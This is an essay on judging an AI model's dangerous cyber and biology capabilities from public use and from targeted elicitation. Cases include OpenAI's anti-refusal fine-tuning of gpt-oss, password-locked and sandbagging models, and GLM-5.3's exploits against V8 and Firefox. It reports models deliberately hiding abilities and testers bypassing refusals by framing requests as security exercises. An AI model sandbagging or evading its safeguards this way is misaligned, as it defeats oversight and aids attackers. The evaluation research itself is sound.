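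| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
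| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Still, the gains show that a low score can mean just that the model ran out of budget. The other two benchmarks measure hacking. One has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models that took it were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a network, and three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens.

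Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. Someone writing an exploit can easily get this feedback by running it, but someone asking for help with a pathogen can't.

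Attackers can also change their approach after each failure. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that repeatedly refining the prompt improved a hacking agent more than repeating the same attempt. Pass@k is based on identical attempts, so it understates what a persistent attacker could achieve with the same budget. Refining the prompt is a simple form of adversarial search, in which the attacker chooses each trial to be more likely to succeed than the last.

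Fine-tuning has had the least consistent results. It helped nearly double Qwen2.5's score on a mathematics contest for about $20 of computing, but Wallace and colleagues spent far more on training gpt-oss-120b to hack and got an improvement within the margin of error.

The stopping rule prevents testers from giving up as soon as the result suits them. A sensible rule is to continue until more spending stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues measured this by comparing the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

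(y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀(2)

The testers treated a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget as a plateau. If a score rises from 60% to 61% when the budget doubles, the gain is 1/log₁₀(2), or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so they should continue testing.

By this standard, even a small gain counts as continued improvement. With five attempts at each of the 71 hacking challenges, a model was "still improving" if as few as two of its 355 attempts first succeeded in the second half of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a curve may flatten because of a time limit or a poor scaffold, even if the model would have gone further with a different setup.

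### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues carried out most of this procedure before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They wanted to know how dangerous a skilled adversary could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed the adversary could collect specialist data, had strong tools for reinforcement learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

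They studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a worrying level and unlikely to reach it through modest further training. They called their method malicious fine-tuning, and it had two parts:

- **Anti-refusal training.** They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.
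- **Training in the domain.** For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including questions about errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser.

They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with the open-weight models showed how much the release would add to what people could already download. It can also serve as a rule for release decisions.

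The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human comparison | gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, and level with the open-weight models |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below that mark, 1 point above o3, and level with Kimi K2 |
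| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open-weight models |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | None | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

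SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the model's performance. In biology, asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. In hacking, training the model on successful examples and letting it choose the best of several next steps added no more than four points.

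They then estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges by repetition alone. They fitted the formula

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α were 0.5, for example, 400 attempts would count as only 20 independent ones. The estimate came to 367 attempts. They thought an attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code on a private machine, but that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

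They concluded that the fine-tuned model was less capable than o3 on average, and therefore below "High". Its release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also concluded that the model was below "High", and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

### How far to trust the result

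The study gives far better grounds for confidence than several months without a reported incident would have, because we know roughly what the testers tried, what resources they had and where the model failed. But the main conclusion depends on a success threshold, one of the five entries of a testable claim, and outsiders can't see it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

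The threshold matters because the biology result was close. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures, so the result depended heavily on that test. OpenAI responded by checking it more thoroughly and adding the test on unpublished procedures, which o3 and the fine-tuned model also failed.

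Outside reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft. According to the model card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It declined, for instance, to rerun every evaluation with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

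METR also noted that the study didn't cover richer actors. If a biology company retrained the model extensively for its own research and published the new weights, for example, anyone could start from the improved version. Retraining a model and publishing the new weights is an ordinary use of open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data were limited and included no real zero-days, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the first training run. Most of their tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack. But they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made those models look weaker than an attacker could make them and so exaggerated what gpt-oss added.

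The model failed every trial on the simulated networks, but it could still succeed some of the time. The model card reports 30 trials per evaluation. By the rule of three, 30 failures at one network are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries.

The hacking tests also didn't cover explaining flaws like the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a task that turned out to matter. gpt-oss-120b later did this for Stanislav Fort. That doesn't prove OpenAI wrong about "High", since running an attack is much harder than explaining a flaw. But capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks would not have directly measured whether the model could explain such flaws.

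### Planting what a search should find

A failed search is informative only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Software testers can measure this with fault seeding. One person secretly adds known faults to a program, and others test the program as usual. Suppose that they find 8 of 10 planted faults, along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 80% of the total. The program therefore had about

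12 × 10 / 8 = 15

real faults, and about three remain.

The estimate is rough because there are so few planted faults. Finding 8 of 10 fits a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, so there could be between 12 and 27 real faults. A worse problem is that people tend to plant obvious faults. If the testers found 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real ones, the program had 30 real faults and 18 remain.

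For a dangerous capability, the detection rate is more useful than the estimated total. If the testers always report what they find, the detection rate equals q, the probability that the search would have exposed the capability if the model had it. If a team detects 80% of planted abilities and then finds no dangerous capability, a 20% suspicion that the model has one falls to about 5%. If real abilities are harder to detect and the true rate is 40%, the suspicion falls only to 13%. Testers can measure much of their q, while the 63% used for the hypothetical year of public use came from a series of assumptions.

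### Models with a hidden ability

The equivalent of a planted fault is a model that researchers have trained to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer programming problems as poorly as a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers knew the password, so they could measure the full ability and then see how much of it other methods recovered without the password. They tested programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and an artificial task.

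*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test more realistic by having one team try to find what another had hidden. Two of the five models underperformed on purpose, and the searching team did not know which. The team classified one of the five correctly after 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, and two after another 80 person-hours with permission.

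Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with examples, anti-refusal training and fine-tuning on models of this kind. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested the simpler method of writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. The table shows what each method recovered.

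| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Varied greatly and unpredictably (Taylor and colleagues) | One model with a hidden ability gained less than some honest models |
| Starting the model's answer | Part of the ability | Did not restore all of it |
| Anti-refusal training | Nothing (Taylor and colleagues) | The models were giving wrong answers, not refusing |
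| Reinforcement learning, without examples | Most of the ability in programming and code criticism (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Mathematics, where the locked model was too weak to find good answers |
| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Much of the ability, if the model was hiding it on many tasks | Models that underperformed on only one kind of task |
| Fine-tuning on correct examples of the task | All or nearly all in most cases, often from one example | Code criticism, and cases where the examples came from a weak model |

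Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good example was often enough to recover the ability when the answers were long, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many they used.

Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning on biology and AI research tasks by avoiding the answers it would have rewarded. Fine-tuning on examples quickly restored the models' ability to do these tasks, but a team that had used only reinforcement learning would have concluded that the models lacked it.

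Fine-tuning on examples has worked, but it requires someone who can supply a correct example. For many hacking tasks, a tester can write one or take it from a stronger model. If a model could do something that no person or available model can demonstrate, testers would have to rely on the less dependable methods. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out this limitation.

In one case, Taylor and colleagues raised a model's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points by fine-tuning it on one example, although the password raised it by only 13. Some honest models also gained about 10 points on other tests. Such gains make it harder to prove that a model was hiding something, but they are not a problem when measuring the most that attackers could get from it.

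The planted abilities may also be too easy to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that when an ability is trivial to recover, recovering it is stronger evidence that it was poorly hidden than that the method works well. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to be good at the tasks shortly before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had hidden the ability from the start of their training, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. Their method also deals with abilities that the right prompt would bring out, so it can't measure how reliably testers would find abilities that a new scaffold or a large fine-tuning run could add.

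The 80% in the fault-seeding example is therefore a best case for a search of this kind, and the detection rate for a real, unfamiliar capability is probably lower. But readers can dispute a detection rate that a developer publishes, even an optimistic one, while the public record includes no such rate.

### How the two searches compare

| | Public use | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly people with no training in the hazardous task | People chosen for the task |
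| Budget per attempt | About 5,400 tokens for an average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 | Up to 100 million tokens in the AI Security Institute's tests |
| Variety | Millions of people with different purposes, tools and languages | A few tasks and a few methods |
| Persistence | Few people persist with one task, but use continues for years | Many attempts at one task over days or weeks |
| Reporting | Unknown, and lowest among people who intend harm | Complete within the team; outsiders depend on what it publishes |

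One attempt at 50 million tokens applies as much text to a single goal as about 9,000 average OpenRouter requests use in total.

Targeted search can also be cheap for the evidence it provides. The search that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost at most $20 a run. At that price, 300 failed runs would cost about $6,000 and rule out a success rate above 1% for that model and method. The hypothetical year of public use provided only as much evidence as 100 fully reported attempts.

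Public use is more varied than deliberate testing. Those 300 runs may all use the same scaffold, which would test only one method, and an attacker might use another. Players of a text adventure discovered step-by-step prompting, and no sensible test plan for a language model in 2020 would have included that game. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of. OpenAI's study covered two domains, so a hazard in a third would have gone unnoticed unless users came across it.

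The public also has more time. Testers have to finish before a release, and may leave things out to meet the schedule. Taylor and colleagues' searching team ran out of time before it could fine-tune the models on tasks that involved tools, so it missed one of the two underperforming models. Later analysis showed that a single example would have exposed it. Users can keep trying for years, with scaffolds that did not exist when the testers finished. The last of the Qwen2.5 discoveries took 13 months, longer than most developers would be willing to wait.

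Deliberate testing and public use can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Testers can collect the unusual methods that users post and try them on hazardous tasks with an adequate budget. A developer could plant a harmless ability in a released model and time how long the public takes to report it. This would replace some of the guesswork about q with measurement, but only for harmless abilities that people are happy to talk about.

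The comparison of reporting assumes testers are willing to publish bad news. A company testing its own model has a commercial reason to withhold it, and outsiders can't count failed safety tests they never hear about. Independent testers with a right to publish therefore provide stronger evidence than a developer's account, even when both use the same methods.

### What a failed search can rule out

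A targeted search that finds nothing still gives only an upper limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. As with public use, the next person may do something the testers didn't. But testers can describe exactly what they did, so they can say what their evidence doesn't cover.

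The most useful description gives the money and the method. "The model can't build a browser exploit" is too broad for any finite search to support. A team could support a statement like this one:

The model never built a complete exploit in 300 attempts costing $6,000. The testers removed its refusals and used a named scaffold, but did not fine-tune it on exploits. Anyone using the same method would probably succeed less than 1% of the time.

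Readers can compare this with the attacker they have in mind. The search is good evidence about an attacker with $5,000 and ordinary tools, but weak evidence about one with $5 million and experts who can fine-tune the model. In the second case, readers can also see which further test would help. The same form also works for tests on real software, such as the browser experiments by the research organisation Epoch AI that the next section describes.

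A skilled team at OpenAI did not make gpt-oss-120b more capable than o3 overall in biology or hacking. The team had a computing budget in the millions of dollars and OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, but used simple scaffolds and a limited set of training tasks. The result applies to most criminals, who have less money and worse tools, but not to a state willing to spend ten times as much or a later attacker with a much better scaffold.

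A single score also doesn't show how fast performance was still improving when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of compute used. Suppose two models each solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a budget of $1,000 per task, but the last tenfold increase in spending raised the first model's score by 1 point and the second's by 15. An attacker with $10,000 per task can expect much more from the second model, although the two would look equally safe in a report that gave only their final scores.

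## A test case: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, June to November 2026

We can check the argument from public use against what happened with two open-weight models from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Both have the same base model, the product of the first large training run, and differ only in their post-training. The public had GLM-5.2 for two months before Z.ai showed what more training could do with it. The public then had GLM-5.3 for about two months before the research organisation Epoch AI announced that the model could break into a current web browser.

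### What testers found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and the public learned very quickly that the model was good at hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated its hacking ability by 25 June. ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reported that Graphistry found it matched Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on capture-the-flag challenges, and that Russian-language hacker forums were sharing ways around its refusals within days.

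The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished a more careful assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two main cyber tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn 16 flags per flaw, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker wants, and its score is the share of all flags captured. The second test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

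| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Graphistry's comparison with Opus 4.8 had overstated its capability, at least by these tests.

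The UK's AISI reached a similar conclusion on 17 July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

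CAISI's refusal tests help explain why casual probing can mislead. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks that gave it up to 300 turns to build an exploit. A user who typed an openly criminal request would probably have been refused and might have concluded that the model was safe, even though it would have attempted the same work if it had been presented as a technical exercise.

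Neither institute carried out the whole procedure for targeted elicitation. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and said its results were therefore likely to be slight underestimates. Neither reported training GLM-5.2 further to see how much better at hacking it could become.

### Two months later, on the same base

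Z.ai did that training itself. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym: building exploits, 869 tasks, limit of six hours each | 39 solved | 130 solved |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for 41 flaws in V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |

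GLM-5.3 was modestly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, which GLM-5.2 already did well, and far better at turning them into exploits. Z.ai doesn't seem to have exaggerated the improvement by testing the old model badly, as developers often do. Its score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was 24.4%, while CAISI had measured 21.4% and a joint British and American test in July measured 24%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

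The ExploitBench percentages may understate the change, because a model can collect many flags without finishing an exploit. In the joint test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2, but did not run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2 probably managed this rarely or never. In Anthropic's later test, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in about one in eight attempts.

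Z.ai called the new cyber ability "emergent" and wrote in its model card that it had developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company seems to have been surprised by how far this training carried over to building exploits.

### Whether public use could have shown it

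If CAISI and AISI measured GLM-5.2 roughly correctly, the published model could not do what GLM-5.3 does, so another billion conversations with it would not have revealed the ability. To find it, someone would have had to train the model further and test the result.

The obstacles were considerable. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so running it takes a server full of expensive processors, and training it takes many more. Z.ai's model card gives no figure for the cost of the extra training. In *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026), Nathan Lambert quotes the company's explanation that it used "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". An environment is a simulated job, with tools and a way of scoring the result. Lambert thinks that such environments and the systems for running them at scale are hard to copy, and that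 Z.ai is unusually skilled at post-training.

Outsiders would have had to start from the finished GLM-5.2, because the model card for GLM-5.3 lists no base model without post-training. That may not have been much of a handicap, since Constellation Research describes GLM-5.3 as post-trained on GLM-5.2. If this is literally true, Z.ai started from the same file that everybody else could download.

Very few users fine-tune a model of this size, or at least very few publish the result. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 shows 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned versions. The page doesn't count private versions, and a government or criminal group would keep its version private.

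In the formula for silence, suppose an outsider had a 2% chance of running comparable training within two months and publishing the result, which seems generous. Somebody who thought in June that such training had a 50% chance of doubling GLM-5.2's exploit scores should have lowered that estimate only to 49.5% after two months of public use, on the eve of Z.ai's announcement.

The V8 claim in the first section allowed a team $10,000, and nobody has shown that this would be enough to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, so it would be unfair to say that GLM-5.2's users overlooked something within easy reach. For a team with that budget, the public record and the institutes' tests may have been about right. A state or a large company can spend more, and Z.ai proved that an organisation with enough skill and computing power could get this much more out of the same base model, whether the training revealed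 an ability or added one. AISI's phrase "slightly underestimates" is plausible for an attacker who only writes better prompts and scaffolds, but much too mild for one who can train the model.

A crude forecast from the institutes' tests would have done better than watching users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months gives a date between early August and early November for an open-weight model of similar ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, within that range. AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. One success is weak evidence that the method works, but it did produce a date that could be tested.

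### Testing GLM-5.3

Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate the model. Outside testers already knew what to look for when Z.ai released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic cited this finding when they published their own tests on 29 September. According to Blanco's summary of those tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 56 times. If both models made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 410 attempts were apparently ten at each of ExploitBench's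 41 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Readers may want to discount Anthropic's account because the company sells a closed competitor and had warned about this kind of release, but the other testers mostly agree with it. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

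A success rate of one in eight matters a good deal to an attacker who can check the result. At that rate, ten independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one working exploit. The attempts in Anthropic's test were probably not independent, so an attacker's chance would be lower with a single hard flaw and higher with many flaws to choose from.

### A quiet month

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued that little had changed. His case is better than most arguments from public use.

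In his post of 30 October, Lambert was responding to specific fears expressed in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", and Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". GLM-5.3 then made a comparable ability available to everyone, and the disaster did not happen. Lambert inferred that an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new order of risk.

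The kind of disaster people feared would almost certainly be reported. A criminal can keep a working exploit secret for months, but if banks, hospitals and power companies failed one after another, everyone would know within hours, even if nobody could say which model was responsible. Because the probability of reporting is close to one for harm on that scale, the absence of reported disasters that Lambert cites is much more informative than the absence of reports about hidden capabilities.

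He also had an explanation for the calm. According to a summary of *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had argued in April that downloading the weights is not enough to reproduce a model's effectiveness, because users also need the computing power and tools to run it. A working exploit is also only one stage of an attack, and defenders can run the same model on their own software, as Fasano and colleagues accept. If all this is right, we would expect strong cyber capabilities to spread without an immediate collapse, as Lambert observed.

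The quiet month should lower someone's estimate of the risk more if they expected harm soon after release. Suppose one person gave a 30% chance to a disaster in the first weeks, and that the public would have had a 95% chance of learning about it. After the quiet month, the chance that it happened unnoticed is about 2%. Suppose another person gave the same 30% chance to a disaster at some point in the first year, equally likely on any day. By 6 October, roughly 39 days had passed, about a tenth of the year, so their estimate should fall only to about 28%.

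Some critics expected the harm to build slowly. Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminals who manage teams of hacking agents on their own machines and use them at every stage of a break-in. He writes that most of the criminal economy has no single bottleneck that a model could remove. If so, criminal output would rise gradually as people rebuilt their operations around the new tools, and one month is too early to see much of the increase.

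Lambert's argument is weakest where it applies the calm of September to a release in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time, the companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Many flaws were still unpatched in August, so this head start was incomplete, but a leak in April would have given defenders none. The calm of September is therefore only weak evidence about what happens when such a model is released without months of preparation.

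### Black October

The calm did not last through October. Late that month, people began to speak of "Black October" after a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Lambert's post names PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, where many companies store their code, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

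Lambert does not attribute any of this to an open-weight model. He notes that cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before capable AI models existed, which makes the Binance case a poor indicator. The surge in disclosures may mean that defenders are searching harder, many of them with closed models, since somebody who discloses a flaw usually wants it fixed. It may also mean that attackers had started using flaws which defenders then noticed. If an attacker ran GLM-5.3 on private machines, investigators would have few ways to tell. The lack of attribution therefore doesn't prove that open weights played no part, but this evidence is too ambiguous to count October against Lambert's prediction.

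On 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong about the risks of open-weight models (*Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, 2026). Five days later, Lambert decided that he mostly had not been wrong, but he now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what he expected, which was a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the people who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe.

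He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and he thought only the first had happened. He saw the overstretched responders as "the system working". That is a reasonable reading of October, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because responders would have been overstretched whether they were coping or about to fail.

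I think the two months after the release were good evidence against an immediate and obvious collapse, which some people had feared, but weak evidence about gradual or hidden harm. At the end of October, it was still unknown what open weights had contributed, if anything, to that month's events. Lambert's calm post had needed revision within three weeks, although no one had shown that an open-weight model caused any harm.

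### Breaking into Firefox

On the day Lambert published his reassessment, Epoch AI reported an experiment that bears more on capability than on harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe using GLM-5.3 against Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users.

They exploited a delay called the patch gap. Firefox is open source, so a fix usually appears in the public code before users receive the updated browser. Turning such a fix into an exploit used to take an expert a long time.

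GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox without human help. The researchers gave it only the information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to develop an attack. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. This worked against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

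The hidden flaw in the fix was often only the first step in an attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a memory bug to read and change data inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. It worked through crashes and dead ends until it had added the stages it needed to reach the file. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, making later attacks of this kind harder.

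Once everything was in place, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Spread over six versions, that comes to about $16,700 each. A second attacker who obtained the finished setup would pay only the $1,000. So whether a claim about attackers limited to $10,000 is true depends on whether someone else has already done the preparation, and the answer can change as soon as that person publishes.

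No safeguard stopped the researchers. They described the task as a security exercise and otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked them.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on those. They say this is not strong evidence that Chrome is out of reach, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. If the whole sum had gone on independent attempts at $1,000 each, there would have been 100 failures, and by the rule of three the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. There were probably fewer attempts, since some of the money presumably went on preparation, and they all came from one team with one general approach. The result shows only that GLM-5.3 did not compromise Chrome in October 2026 with about $100,000 of computing and Epoch's methods.

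The failure also doesn't contradict Anthropic's V8 results. An exploit for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives an attacker initial access inside the browser, but Chrome has further barriers around the engine, similar to those that hindered GLM-5.3 in Firefox.

The quiet month was almost worthless as evidence about the model's capability. Lambert never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took the calm as a sign that the model couldn't do much would have been badly wrong. The model that broke into Firefox had the same weights people had been downloading since the end of August. Discovering what it could do took a team prepared to spend $100,000 and two months on the work and then make the results public.

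Even that result will soon be out of date. When Epoch published, Moonshot AI was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. The company's early benchmark figures suggested that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, so the Chrome experiment would have to be repeated with the new model.

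## Combining the evidence into a judgement that expires

Someone with both a record of public use and the results of a targeted search needs to combine them into one estimate. The estimate also needs an expiry date, because people can learn to draw more capability from the same weights after testing ends.

### Multiplying two updates

In the first section's example, 200 of 1,000 models had a dangerous capability, and public use had a 30% chance of exposing it in each. That left 140 dangerous models among the 940 with no reports, so a model with no reports still had about a 15% probability of having the capability.

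Suppose that testers then search all the silent models with a method that finds the capability 80% of the time. They find it in 112 of the 140 and miss 28. The 800 harmless models also pass, so 28 of the 828 remaining models have the capability, or about 3.4%. In terms of odds, we start at 1 to 4, multiply by 0.7 for the quiet year and by 0.2 for the search:

1/4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.035

The search accounts for most of the drop in probability. On its own, it would have missed 40 of the 200, leaving a probability of 4.8%. The quiet year lowers that by only 1.4 percentage points.

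We can multiply the two updates only if the searches fail for different reasons. The calculation assumes that the testers find 80% of the capabilities that the public missed, just as they would in a fresh sample. But the capabilities that the public missed are probably harder to find, so the testers may struggle with them too.

### When both searches miss the same thing

If the testers use the scaffolds and prompts that users have already shared, and would find everything the public could find, they still miss 40 of the 200. The probability is then 4.8% whether or not we count the quiet year. At the other extreme, the public might expose all 40 that the testers miss, which would make the probability zero. So if the two detection rates are 30% and 80%, the probability lies between zero and 4.8%.

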